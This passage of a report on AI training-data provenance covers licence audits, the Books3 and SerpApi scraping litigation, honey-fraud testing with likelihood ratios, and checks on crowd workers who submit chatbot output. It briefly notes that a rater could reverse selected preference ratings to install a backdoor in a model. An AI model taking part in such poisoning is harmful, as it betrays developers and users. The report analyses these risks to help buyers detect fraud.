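| Datasets | Finding | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | No declared licence | Identify the creators and ask them |
| 3 | Share-alike terms that the Apache-2.0 label omits | Ask a lawyer whether the planned use triggers them |
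| 9 | Some other declared licence | Get the text and check who applied the label |

So far, at most nine of the 21 datasets could support the model's permissive label. The company may decide to accept the risk if it only wants to search its own files with the model, but it should finish checking the list if it plans to sell a model trained on the same data.

A first pass through 21 datasets may take only an afternoon, but a large developer has hundreds of sources. Software companies already use programs such as Black Duck, which trace the components in a product and warn when their licences conflict. Jewitt and colleagues found no equivalent tool that follows a dataset through a model and into an application. Until someone builds one, it makes sense to start with the few datasets that many others draw on.

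### Books3 and *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Books3 would have passed a check of its licence label. According to a brief account by Jewitt and colleagues, it contained 196,640 books from a pirate library called Bibliotik. The rights holders had not given permission, yet the dataset circulated labelled with the MIT licence, which was written for software and allows almost any use.

Step 4 would have exposed the problem, because whoever assembled Books3 could hardly have held the rights to nearly 200,000 books. Developers still used it to train models including Anthropic's Claude, Meta's LLaMA and BloombergGPT, and each developer released its model under its own terms. A customer who read those terms would have found neither the false MIT label nor any sign of piracy. It is also hard to prove from a model's answers that it was trained on a particular book. In 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance, which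 represents rights holders, forced the withdrawal of Books3. This stopped official distribution but couldn't remove the books from models already trained on them.

The June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* accepted the training as fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, but did not accept acquiring and keeping pirated copies. The $1.5 billion settlement, which received final approval on 20 July 2026, therefore mainly concerned how the books were obtained and kept, not what the model learned from them. A developer in the same position would need to show how it got each book, and a licence label on a dataset cannot replace a receipt or a contract as evidence.

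Jewitt and colleagues conclude that other companies that took books from the same sources face the same claims. That seems likely, but the ruling came from a single district court and the parties settled before an appeals court reviewed it, so other judges are free to disagree on either point.

### Scraping firms as intermediaries

Developers can also lose track of permissions when they buy data from firms that scrape websites. The owner may have licensed the material to someone else on strict conditions, but the scraped copy arrives without those conditions attached.

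Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) accuses three such firms, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, of working this way. Reddit blocks scrapers on its site, so the firms allegedly took its users' posts from Google's search results instead. Reddit alleges that they opened almost three billion results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025. The fourth defendant, Perplexity, is an AI company and SerpApi customer whose "answer engine" searches for information and writes a reply.

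Google had permission to show the Reddit posts. It reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year, and according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026), Google must not let others extract the content and sell it under the terms of the agreement. Google protects its search results with SearchGuard, a system that sends a small test to each unfamiliar browser. People's browsers pass without their noticing, but most automated programs fail. SerpApi allegedly disguised its programs as people and shared one machine's successful answer with others that had never taken the test.

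Reddit sued mainly under Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids getting around technical barriers that control access to copyrighted works, or supplying tools to do so. Section 1201 concerns how someone reached the material, whereas an ordinary copyright claim concerns copying.

On 31 July 2026, the New York court largely refused the defendants' request to dismiss the case. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* sets out the arguments. The defendants said that SearchGuard could not control access to posts that anyone could read in a browser. The judge compared SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to admit only residents. SerpApi said that search snippets were too short for copyright, but the judge thought this was true of names and slogans, not of excerpts several sentences long. SerpApi also argued that only copyright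 owners may sue, which mattered because Reddit's users wrote most of the posts. It lost that argument because the statute gives a claim to any injured person. SerpApi's chief executive, Julien Khaleghy, had also made a moral argument from the users' authorship, saying in a SerpApi press release (2026) that people posted publicly and freely and that Reddit now wanted to make money from their work.

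Perplexity's defence is the most relevant to data buyers. The company argued that merely buying scraped data creates no liability, and that too many steps separated it from any wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). The judge let the claim proceed because Reddit had plausibly alleged that Perplexity ran the searches itself and chose their settings. A developer that buys a finished file from a scraping firm does neither, so it is in a stronger position than one that directs the scraping, though the ruling doesn't settle whether it would be liable.

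The judge dismissed some of Reddit's claims. The claim about tools that defeat copy protection failed because SearchGuard controls only access. The claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment failed because federal copyright law overrides them. At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would amount to valid claims if they were true, and nobody has yet proved what SerpApi or Perplexity did.

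The case also concerns retrieval rather than training. Perplexity allegedly put the snippets in a database that its engine consults to answer questions, and Perplexity says it does not train AI models on content. The ruling is still relevant to training data, by inference, because the claim is about getting past the barrier, which a scraper does the same way whatever the customer later does with the text.

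### Why Google lost

Google brought its own suit against SerpApi in California, over the same barrier and under the same section of the DMCA. Google's *Why we’re taking legal action against SerpApi’s unlawful scraping* accused SerpApi of taking content that Google licenses from others and reselling it. The court dismissed the suit in July 2026, eleven days before the New York ruling.

PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) gives two reasons why Google lost. Many search results contain nothing protected by copyright, and the judge permanently dismissed that part of the claim. Other results include licensed pictures, but the DMCA covers a barrier only if it operates with the copyright owner's authority. Google said it had licences but gave no facts about their terms.

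Google tried again in August, citing four supposed sources of authority: its licence from Reddit, agreements with two unnamed companies, and its own privacy policy. SerpApi objected that Google had described these documents without showing the court their terms. SerpApi's *Google Tried Again. We're Moving to Dismiss Their Claims a Second Time* added that the only specific works Google had identified were two old photographs of baseball players, which SerpApi said were both out of copyright. On 9 November the judge rejected all four sources.

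Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, stresses that the judge has not declared the scraping lawful. She gave Google until 30 November to amend its complaint again. The two courts in fact agree on a good deal:

| Question | Reddit's case, New York | Google's case, California |
|---|---|---|
| Can a company sue if it doesn't own the copyright? | Yes | Yes |
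| Would SerpApi's alleged disguises count as getting around SearchGuard? | Yes | Yes |
| Does SearchGuard control access to copyrighted works? | Plausibly, for Reddit excerpts | Not where results contain none |
| Did the owners authorise it? | Plausibly | Google has not shown it |

They differ most on the last question, and much of the difference comes from paperwork. Reddit described specific restrictions in its agreement with Google and could point to the rights that users grant when they sign up. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* concludes that companies should document who may use their data and who may protect it. Google was one tier further from the authors and could not show that its authority came from them. A developer that buys a licence from a broker is in the same position as Google, so it should ask for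 the text of the broker's own licence, since a court may give little weight to a description of one.

### If training is fair use

Some developers would consider much of this tracing unnecessary. If training on copyrighted text is fair use, they need no licence for it, and a share-alike label lost two steps earlier makes no difference. *Bartz* supports this view on the training itself, as does *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), where the court accepted Meta's fair use defence on the evidence before it. But Jewitt and colleagues note in the February audit that American courts decide fair use case by case, and the defendant has to prove it. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), the court rejected the defence in a case where the product arguably competed with the source of the data.

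A successful fair use defence may not cover everything a developer does, as Anthropic found. A separate claim against Meta, over distributing files while it downloaded them, continued after the fair use ruling. Reddit's case against SerpApi is about access, but fair use could become relevant again because US appeal courts disagree on whether bypassing a barrier is unlawful without some link to infringement. The New York judge found a plausible link and did not address that disagreement.

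Developers can also be sued for breach of contract, to which fair use is not a defence. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for breach of contract, among other things. Federal copyright law can override some claims of this kind, as it did with two of Reddit's claims against SerpApi, but a developer would be unwise to rely on that.

Redistributing material is riskier than training on it. A developer that publishes a dataset, or builds somebody else's model into a product, is redistributing the work, and licence conditions apply directly to redistribution. American courts have enforced open-source software licence conditions under copyright law, and in 2024 a French appeal court ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay substantial damages for violating the GPL. Fair use is also an American doctrine, and courts in Britain, where Getty Images sued the image-model developer Stability AI, apply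 different law.

The fair use argument is strongest for an American developer that obtained its copy of the data lawfully, signed nothing restricting how it uses the data, doesn't share it and doesn't compete with the source. For that developer, a missing share-alike label on Wikipedia text is a minor risk. It would still have to prove how it got the data, and disclosure laws may require it to name its sources even if the training was fair use.

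## Designing and reading a test of origin: what honey testing shows

Licences, invoices and certificates can be false, so a buyer may want to test the goods directly. This was fairly easy in the horsemeat case, because a beef burger should contain no horse DNA. Honey is harder to test because some syrups contain much the same sugars, so laboratories have to infer its origin from small differences that also vary naturally. Tests of where a text came from face the same difficulty, so honey is a better guide to them than horsemeat.

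### Carbon isotopes

About 1% of carbon atoms are carbon-13, which is slightly heavier than ordinary carbon-12. Plants take in proportionally less carbon-13 than the air contains, and how much less depends on how they make sugar. Most plants that bees visit use a process called C3, while maize and sugar cane use one called C4, which leaves more carbon-13 in their sugar.

A laboratory can use this difference to look for maize or cane syrup:

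1. It extracts the protein from the honey. Syrup contains almost no protein, so this part keeps the isotope ratio of the original honey.
2. It measures the ratio of carbon-13 to carbon-12 in the protein and in the whole honey. Chemists express the ratio in parts per thousand above or below a standard, and the values for honey are negative.
3. It compares the two values. A gap wider than natural variation suggests added sugar.

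Suppose, in round figures, that a genuine honey and its protein both measure −25 and that maize syrup measures −10. If a trader replaces a fifth of the honey with syrup, the mixture measures 0.8 × (−25) + 0.2 × (−10) = −22. The protein still measures −25, and the gap of three units reveals the added syrup.

Rice, wheat and sugar beet are C3 plants, like most of the flowers. If the trader uses rice syrup that measures −26, the mixture comes to −25.2, and a gap of 0.2 is well within natural variation. A newer version of the test separates the sugars and compares them with each other as well as with the protein. According to Ždiniaková and colleagues, isotope analysis can detect maize or cane syrup above 1% of the honey, but rice, wheat or beet syrup only above 10%.

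The cut-offs for the newer version came from a sample of 451 honeys believed to be genuine. A British expert group pointed out in its *Review of methods applied in the ‘From the Hives’ survey* (2025) that the sample did not appear to include any genuine mānuka, an expensive New Zealand honey. A natural process in mānuka lowers the carbon-13 in its protein, so pure mānuka can look adulterated.

### The EU survey

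Between late 2021 and early 2022, European authorities took random samples from 320 consignments of imported honey. Ždiniaková and colleagues tested them at the European Commission's research centre and reported in 2023 that 147 (46%) were suspicious. The older isotope test could still detect maize and cane syrup, as designed, but it was not effective in finding the suspicious consignments. The researchers concluded that fraudsters had switched to syrups made mostly from rice, wheat or beet.

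Ždiniaková and colleagues warned that their results, including the 46% figure, describe the sampling period and should not be generalised to other situations. An earlier European survey found problems in 14% of samples, but it used less sensitive methods, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that fraud tripled. The tests also could not measure how much syrup a honey contained.

A sample counted as suspicious if it failed any one of six checks. This rule catches more fraud than a single check would, but it also wrongly flags more genuine honey. If each check wrongly flagged 5% of genuine honeys, and the errors were independent, the six together would flag 26% of them. The real error rates are unknown. The British reviewers complained that the survey gave no detection limits for several markers, which made it hard to tell added syrup from traces left by legitimate bee feeding.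 They preferred the phrase "flag for further investigation" to "suspicious".

Few of the suspicions had led to penalties when the results came out. The European Commission's *Questions and answers surrounding Honey adulteration* (2023) reports that authorities investigated 44 businesses and had sanctioned seven of them over added sugars. This doesn't clear the others, since most national authorities used official laboratory methods that are poor at proving sophisticated adulteration.

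### DNA and chemical profiles

DNA barcoding identifies a species from stretches of its genetic code. In *Developing a New Testing Methodology for Honey Authentication*, Anastasiadi, Kevei and colleagues tried using it to detect syrup in British honey. They tested for rice DNA with the polymerase chain reaction, the method used in the horsemeat survey. Each round of copying roughly doubles the amount of DNA, so the fewer rounds it takes to detect rice, the more rice DNA there was at the start. One pure honey needed about 37 rounds, but only 27 to 29 with 1% rice syrup, which implies hundreds of times more rice DNA.

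The markers for sugar beet worked on the plant but not on beet syrup, probably because refining leaves too little usable DNA. Eight of 16 pure honeys gave a faint rice signal, so the researchers set a cut-off that all the pure honeys would pass. All 14 honeys that they could test with 5% of one rice syrup added then correctly failed. However, another commercial rice syrup gave too weak a signal to reach the cut-off even undiluted, so honey adulterated with it would probably pass. The Food Standards Agency's *Exploring new methods to protect honey authenticity in the UK* (2025) describes the method as a proof of concept that needs more work before anyone can rely on it for imports and blends, which make up most of the British market.

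Regulators have acted on weak DNA evidence before. Daniells (2026), in *Timeline*, recounts how a flawed barcoding study set off the New York attorney general's 2015 investigation of herbal supplements and led to action against retailers. The study was retracted in 2024.

Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) profiling tests honey without requiring the laboratory to guess which syrup a fraudster used. The laboratory puts the honey in a strong magnetic field and sends radio waves through it. Hydrogen atoms respond at slightly different frequencies depending on the molecule they belong to, so the responses form a profile of many ingredients at once. Software compares this profile with a *reference database*, a collection of samples of known origin. An unusual profile may mean that the honey contains syrup or that the database contains too few honeys like it.

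### The dispute over reference databases

Commercial NMR databases hold data on more than 20,000 honeys, far more than most published studies include, but their owners keep them private. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether the samples were genuine or whether the databases cover the honey being tested. An Australian government review raised the concern that laboratories were judging local honey by ranges based mainly on European and Asian samples. Bad publicity over NMR results reportedly cut Australian honey sales by 15% to 30%.

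Walker, Cowen and colleagues (2022), in *Honey authenticity*, examined three laboratory certificates behind a British newspaper story about syrup in supermarket honey. The isotope test found no maize or cane sugar. The NMR analysis found "foreign sugars", but the laboratory did not disclose which. In one jar, NMR measured 51 milligrams per kilo of a compound that forms when honey is heated or stored, while another method measured 37. The legal limit is 40, so the jar failed by NMR and passed by the other method.

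*From beehive to jar* (Mumford, 2021) explains that, because the databases are not always open to scrutiny, the Food Standards Agency advises local authorities not to take enforcement action on NMR results alone. It advises them to also trace the honey back towards the hive, look at other tests and talk to the business. In 2025, the agency still recommended weighing several kinds of evidence.

In the EU survey, 66 of 89 Chinese consignments were suspicious. Food Manufacture's *Honey authenticity* reports the importers' explanation that Chinese beekeepers often harvest early and remove the water by machine, which may produce false signs of fraud. Some chemistry supports the claim. Bees' enzymes break down large sugar molecules as honey matures in the hive, so early harvesting may leave more of them. Honey with a lot of yeast may also contain more mannose, a sugar that laboratories use as a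 marker for syrup. These two kinds of marker most often made samples suspicious in the survey, and the British reviewers gave both little weight.

But nobody has shown by experiment that early harvesting produces the mannose. Critics also say that machine-dried honey isn't properly honey, because under the international definition bees leave honey in the comb "to ripen and mature". If they are right, a test that flags such honey has found a real fault, though not the added syrup it was designed to detect. A tester has to decide in advance whether to test for syrup or for failure to ripen in the hive.

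### Questioning a database

In April 2025 a British working group under Michael Walker and David Hoyland published a *Framework for interrogation of honey authenticity databases* (2025). (Both men had also taken part in the review of the EU survey, so the two documents are not fully independent.) The framework gives investigators 150 questions for a database's owner. They cover four main matters:

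- what the owner built the database to test, and what it is unsuitable for
- how the owner knows that each reference honey is genuine
- whether the samples cover the relevant plants, regions, seasons and processing methods
- whether the laboratory compares a honey with the whole database or only part of it

The group tried the questions on one database owner, who could answer most of them fairly easily. Owners had earlier offered to give regulators access to their databases only in formal enforcement disputes, so the framework recommends confidentiality agreements and independent experts.

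It also recommends *evaluative reporting*, which forensic scientists use in criminal cases. Before looking at the result, the analyst writes down two competing claims, such as "this honey is adulterated" and "this honey is genuine". The analyst then estimates how probable the result would be if each claim were true. Dividing one probability by the other gives the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly the result favours one claim over the other. In the framework, a ratio of up to 10 counts as weak support, up to 100 as moderate, up to 1,000 as moderately strong and up to 10,000 as strong.

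### From a test result to a probability of fraud

The odds that a product is fraudulent depend on both the likelihood ratio and how common fraud is among such goods, which statisticians call the *base rate*. A likelihood ratio of 100 therefore does not by itself mean that fraud is 100 times more likely than honesty.

The rule for combining the two follows from the definition of probability. Call fraud F, genuine goods G and the test result E. The probability that goods are fraudulent and also give the result can be written in two ways:

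P(F and E) = P(F) × P(E given F) = P(E) × P(F given E)

The same holds for genuine goods, with G in place of F. Dividing the equation for F by the one for G removes P(E) and leaves:

P(F given E) / P(G given E) = [P(F) / P(G)] × [P(E given F) / P(E given G)]

**Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**, where the prior odds are the odds of fraud before the test and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The probability of fraud is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

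One example in the framework uses AFGP, a compound found in rice syrup. One study found none in 106 genuine honeys. Because the compound could still occur naturally, the calculation assumes that the next genuine honey might have contained it, which gives a rate of 1 in 107, or about 0.009. It also assumes that AFGP would be detected in 95% of adulterated honeys. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.009, or about 105, which counts as moderately strong support for adulteration. Adding a second study with 160 clean honeys raises the ratio to about 256.

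The 95% is illustrative and optimistic, because some rice syrups contain very little AFGP and a fraudster may use another syrup altogether. If only half of adulterated honeys gave the result, the ratio would fall from 105 to about 56. According to the framework, a honey without AFGP may still be adulterated.

Mannose shows how much the argument over Chinese harvesting matters. If 1% of genuine honeys contain it, the framework's ratio is 95. But in one study 25% of the honeys contained mannose, all of them Chinese. If that mannose was natural, the ratio falls to about 4. The next table applies the rule to AFGP at 105 and mannose at 4:

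| Share of honeys adulterated before the test | Probability of adulteration if AFGP is found | Probability of adulteration if mannose is found |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 80% |
| 10% | 92% | 31% |
| 1% | 51% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.4% |

The figure is only 51%, even with such a good marker, because genuine honeys far outnumber adulterated ones. If 1% of 10,000 honeys were adulterated, the test would flag 95 of those 100 and about 90 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so nearly half of the flagged honeys would be genuine.

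Walker and colleagues warn against the "prosecutor's fallacy", which confuses the probability of the result if the honey is adulterated with the probability that the honey is adulterated given the result. They would keep prior odds out of laboratory reports, because the choice is subjective and a court should make it after hearing all the evidence. A buyer must choose its own prior. The ratings of motive and opportunity in a vulnerability assessment are a reasonable start, but the buyer should try several values. Walker told Food Manufacture that estimates of honey fraud range from 10% to 70%. At a likelihood ratio of 4, the probability of fraud after a positive test is 31% with a prior of 10% and 90% with a prior of 70%.

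An analyst can multiply the likelihood ratios of several tests only if the tests are independent. Measuring mannose with two instruments gives only one piece of evidence. Different markers can also share an innocent cause. If early harvesting and machine drying produce mannose, large sugar molecules and signs of heating together, then finding all three in one jar may be little stronger evidence than finding one. When two results are closely linked, Walker and colleagues suggest counting only the stronger.

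### Cheating the test

Most tests measure a proxy, something that normally accompanies the quality the buyer wants. Chinese dairies, for example, estimated protein from nitrogen, because nearly all the nitrogen in ordinary milk comes from protein. In 2008 some suppliers watered down their milk and hid this by adding melamine, an industrial chemical that is two-thirds nitrogen by weight. The usual conversion multiplies the weight of nitrogen by 6.38, so a gram of melamine counted as more than four grams of protein. About 300,000 infants fell ill and at least six died. The laboratories had measured the nitrogen correctly, but it was no longer a reliable measure of the protein in the milk.

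A suspected case in New Zealand follows the same pattern. Sellers sometimes grade mānuka honey by its methylglyoxal, which forms naturally from dihydroxyacetone (DHA), another compound in the honey. On 2 December 2026 Airborne Honey recalled three batches because of information that someone had added synthetic DHA. The Ministry for Primary Industries' *Airborne mānuka honey recalled due to a possible illegal addition* (2026) explains that this would raise the honey's apparent grade and so its price. The ministry is still investigating, but says the addition happened before Airborne received the honey.

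European investigators found exporters and importers who regularly sent blends of honey and syrup to accredited laboratories and adjusted the recipe until it was likely to pass. A data supplier with a copy of the buyer's test could presumably do the same much more cheaply. It could rewrite or replace each rejected answer in seconds, and the buyer would see only the answers that passed.

### What a test of origin needs

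A data buyer can hold any test of origin to four requirements drawn from this experience.

The reference samples must resemble the goods being tested. A detector of machine-written text therefore needs genuine work by the same kinds of people on the same kinds of task. A database of newspaper articles, however large, is a poor guide to short chemistry answers by people writing in their second language.

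The test also needs a known *false positive rate*, the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags. Small trials can't establish a low one. If a test flags none of *n* genuine samples, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 106 clean honeys, the rate could therefore be nearly 3%, which would cut the likelihood ratio for AFGP from 105 to about 34. A tester needs about 300 genuine samples without an error to show a rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to show one below 0.1%. The same arithmetic applies to membership inference, which estimates whether a text was in a model's training data, with texts known to have been left out serving as the genuine samples.

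Making a test resistant to cheating is harder, because it conflicts with openness. Outsiders need to examine a test to judge whether accusations based on it are fair, but publishing every detail helps fraudsters get around it. Walker and colleagues suggest confidential disclosure to an independent body that can assess the data. A data buyer could do the same, change some of its checks between deliveries, and regularly test those checks on samples made to evade them. It should also expect a good test to become less useful as suppliers learn about it, as happened with the isotope test.

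Finally, a positive result needs support from a different kind of evidence. The European investigators exposed collusion by combining samples with site inspections, computers and phone records. For purchased data, the equivalents are drafts, task logs and payment records. Suppose that a tenth of similar deliveries are fraudulent and that a test with a likelihood ratio of 4 flags one delivery. The probability that it is fraudulent is then 31%, which is too low to justify an accusation. If the supplier can't produce payment records, and the buyer judges this 20 times as likely from a fraudster as from an honest supplier, the probability rises to about 90%.

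## Checking that purchased human work was done by people

Commissioned answers and ratings rarely show whether a person did the work carefully, or at all. Buyers and vendors therefore check how people work as well as what they deliver, but each check misses some kinds of fraud.

### Chatbots, bad ratings and rented accounts

The simplest fraud is to paste the task into a chatbot and submit its reply. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI had dismissed several for doing this. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, the vendor that suffered the 2026 breach. Mercor said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms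 has used AI for a task.

People can also submit bad ratings without using a chatbot. Another contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox they had tried to sabotage the training by choosing replies at random or deliberately choosing the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating. A hypothetical example suggests that this is roughly right. Suppose honest raters prefer reply A to reply B 80% of the time. If 1% of the ratings are random, the measured preference falls to 79.7%, and if 1% are deliberately reversed, it falls to 79.4%. But a specialist may be the only person who rates a given subject, and someone trying to install a backdoor would reverse only the ratings that helped install it.

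Some workers also use accounts that belong to other people. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a market in accounts on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. Outlier recruits worldwide and pays according to local wages, so the same work earns more through a European or American account. A reporter posing as a Spanish resident met a man with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to open an account in the reporter's name. The reporter would supply a phone number and photo ID, and the man would connect through a residential proxy, which makes internet traffic appear to come from an ordinary home. He said he obtained ten false accounts a day. Other account owners hire a worker abroad and split the pay. One worker said the Canadian owner of his account gave him half.

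Sellers in this market have reasons to exaggerate, and some are swindlers. AlgorithmWatch paid one seller $100 for an account and never received it. People working on rented accounts may be good at the work, so their answers aren't necessarily wrong. But the buyer's records name the wrong person, and nobody has checked the qualifications or country of the person who saw the material.

The best-known allegations about a whole project concern Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises internal documents that Inc. magazine obtained. Scale was supposed to staff the project with experts, but contributors submitted gibberish, wrong information and reasoning written by GPT models. A former manager said that nobody checked whether workers had the required degrees, and that Scale once moved 800 "spammers"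 into the manager's team. Some removed workers reportedly returned by disguising their location. Scale called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. If those safeguards worked, the workers cheated Scale rather than Google. A vendor commits provenance fraud itself if it knowingly sells machine-written work as human.

### Measured rates

In a study from June 2023 (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a detector on two sets of summaries of the same abstracts, one written by people before ChatGPT existed and one by ChatGPT. It classed 21 of the 46 new summaries as machine-written at a threshold of 50% probability and 15 at 98%, which is the source of the often quoted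 range of 33% to 46%. The sample was tiny, but keystroke records gave the result some support, since the detector classed all five summaries typed without any pasting as human.

A larger study the following month, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), used Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. It estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model when nobody told them not to. Asking them not to, and showing the text as an image they couldn't copy, cut the estimate from 27.6% to 15.9%. The researchers also identified 31 workers who showed stronger signs of using a model, such as finishing impossibly fast or pasting text with leftovers from ChatGPT's web page. Only 11 of them admitted using one.

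Newer figures vary much more. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They estimated that under 10% of participants on Prolific used a language model, compared with over 80% on Mechanical Turk. All the participants had approval ratings above 98% on their platform, so selecting people with high ratings from earlier customers did not prevent model use. The estimates rest on signs such as pasting, which cannot show for certain who used a model.

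*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from online workers, and 44 had noticed machine-written responses. The others may have had honest workers or may not have checked. All these studies concern small tasks for researchers, often paying a dollar or two. No one seems to have published a rate of machine-written work for vendors that sell expert work to AI developers. Those vendors could estimate one from their own records, but they have little commercial reason to publish it.

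### Planted questions and agreement between workers

The oldest check, mixing questions with known answers into the work, is effective against random rating. Suppose a worker has to choose the better of two replies, and the vendor has planted ten pairs where the right choice is clear. If the pass mark is eight, a worker who guesses passes 5.5% of the time, and an honest worker who is right nine times out of ten fails 7% of the time. The vendor can reduce both errors by planting more pairs.

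The same check is weak against chatbots, which usually know the answers. Xu and Malkin note that language models can pass typical attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular option, arguably better than people. The check also misses a careful saboteur, who can answer the obvious pairs correctly and reverse only the subtle ones. Xu and Malkin recommend open-ended attention questions, and instructions and questions aimed at the AI. When they tested AI agents that can operate a web browser, the agents often said they were AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people. Asking whether an AI is completing the task may therefore expose some fully automated workers, but not someone who copies a chatbot's reply by hand.

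Vendors also give several people the same task and compare the results. Raters who answer at random stand out because they disagree with everyone else. But two workers who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree, and in a group of three they can outvote the one who did the work. In the Prolific study, Veselovsky and colleagues scored how similar the summaries were to one another. Those that the detector classed as machine-written scored 45.6%, compared with 27.1% for those it classed as human. A vendor that pays a bonus for agreement may be rewarding chatbot use, so it should treat unusually close agreement on open-ended work as a warning. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed machine-written responses, 31.8% had relied on high similarity between workers as a sign.

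### Timing, keystrokes and identity

A record of how someone produced an answer is harder to fake than the answer itself. Typing usually leaves pauses and corrections, whereas a finished paragraph pasted in all at once probably came from somewhere else. In the Prolific study, the detector classed 55% of summaries as machine-written when the worker had copied text, and 9% when the worker had not. Xu and Malkin also found copying and pasting to be a relatively reliable sign.

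Pasted text does not prove that a worker used a chatbot. On Mechanical Turk in 2023, workers pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries, and many had pasted parts of the original abstract to rearrange them. Honest experts may also prefer to draft in a word processor. Checking for pasted text also misses anyone who retypes a chatbot's answer from a second screen. Blocking paste slows cheating but removes this evidence, and when Xu and Malkin blocked it on Mechanical Turk, data quality fell.

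Identity checks can also fail, because asking for a passport and a phone number confirms that an account has a real owner but not that the owner does the work. In the scheme that AlgorithmWatch described, the owner passes these checks honestly and then hands the account to someone else. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it uses identity verification, behavioural signals and fraud detection. These measures seem to have some effect, since one man who claimed to run a team of workers in Kenya complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

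A vendor has to keep checking after an account opens to catch a change of user. Outlier discloses that on monitored projects it may take an image of the worker's screen about once a minute, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). These images can include private messages and other tabs. An automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image. Workers may refuse the monitoring, but then they can't do paid work on those projects.

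In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb objects to invasive tracking and biometric identity checks. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that the complaints describe up to 19 trackers, and that researchers could rebuild a whole work session as a video from the recorded keystrokes and mouse movements. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that some of the trackers belonged to advertising and social media companies. No regulator has ruled on the complaints. Scale called the claims unfounded and said workers consent to its practices.

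Advertising trackers don't show who wrote an answer, so a vendor can drop them without weakening its fraud checks. Face checks and screenshots are harder to judge because they address a real problem. A less intrusive option is to record drafts only inside the task window and ask a random sample of workers to explain a recent answer in a short call. Someone who rented out an account, or who submitted a chatbot's reply without reading it, would struggle to explain the answer.

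### Detectors of machine-written text

Detectors estimate from the wording whether a model wrote a text. The contractors who review other contractors' work for OpenAI are not allowed to use them. According to the internal instructions that Cox obtained, detectors "are not reliable", and reviewers should judge the overall pattern. They look for repetitive words, typical AI punctuation and work finished very quickly. They must not tell a worker why they suspect AI, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

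A detector's reliability depends on which error matters, and the best commercial detectors now rarely mistake human writing for AI writing. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, ran the detector Pangram on 5,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. It wrongly flagged one, a false positive rate of 0.02%, and the true rate is unlikely to exceed 0.11%. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) found that general-purpose models used as detectors also had false positive rates near zero, though one model flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with one of the newer models and $376 with Pangram.

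Detectors miss far more than they wrongly flag. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 language models rewrite abstracts, and Pangram missed between 26.5% and 45.2% of the rewrites, depending on the scientific field. This is a hard test because the content came from people, and answers that a chatbot writes from scratch may be easier to spot. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, caught every machine-written text and flagged none of 200 human ones. But earlier versions of the two disagreed in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), where GPTZero labelled as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI.

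New models cause the worst detection failures. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors on rewrites by each company's earlier models and set them to flag 1% of human abstracts. Most new models made little difference to detection. But a detector trained on OpenAI's earlier models caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5, and one trained on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. The vocabulary of these two models had also changed the most. Detectors trained on OpenAI's latest models also failed on an older one, catching at most 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-4.

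When the researchers ran 23 detectors together, one for each model, they caught nearly all the rewrites but wrongly flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged 0.8% of those abstracts, but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A buyer should therefore retest its detector whenever a major model comes out, and keep old deliveries so it can screen them again.

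### What a flag means

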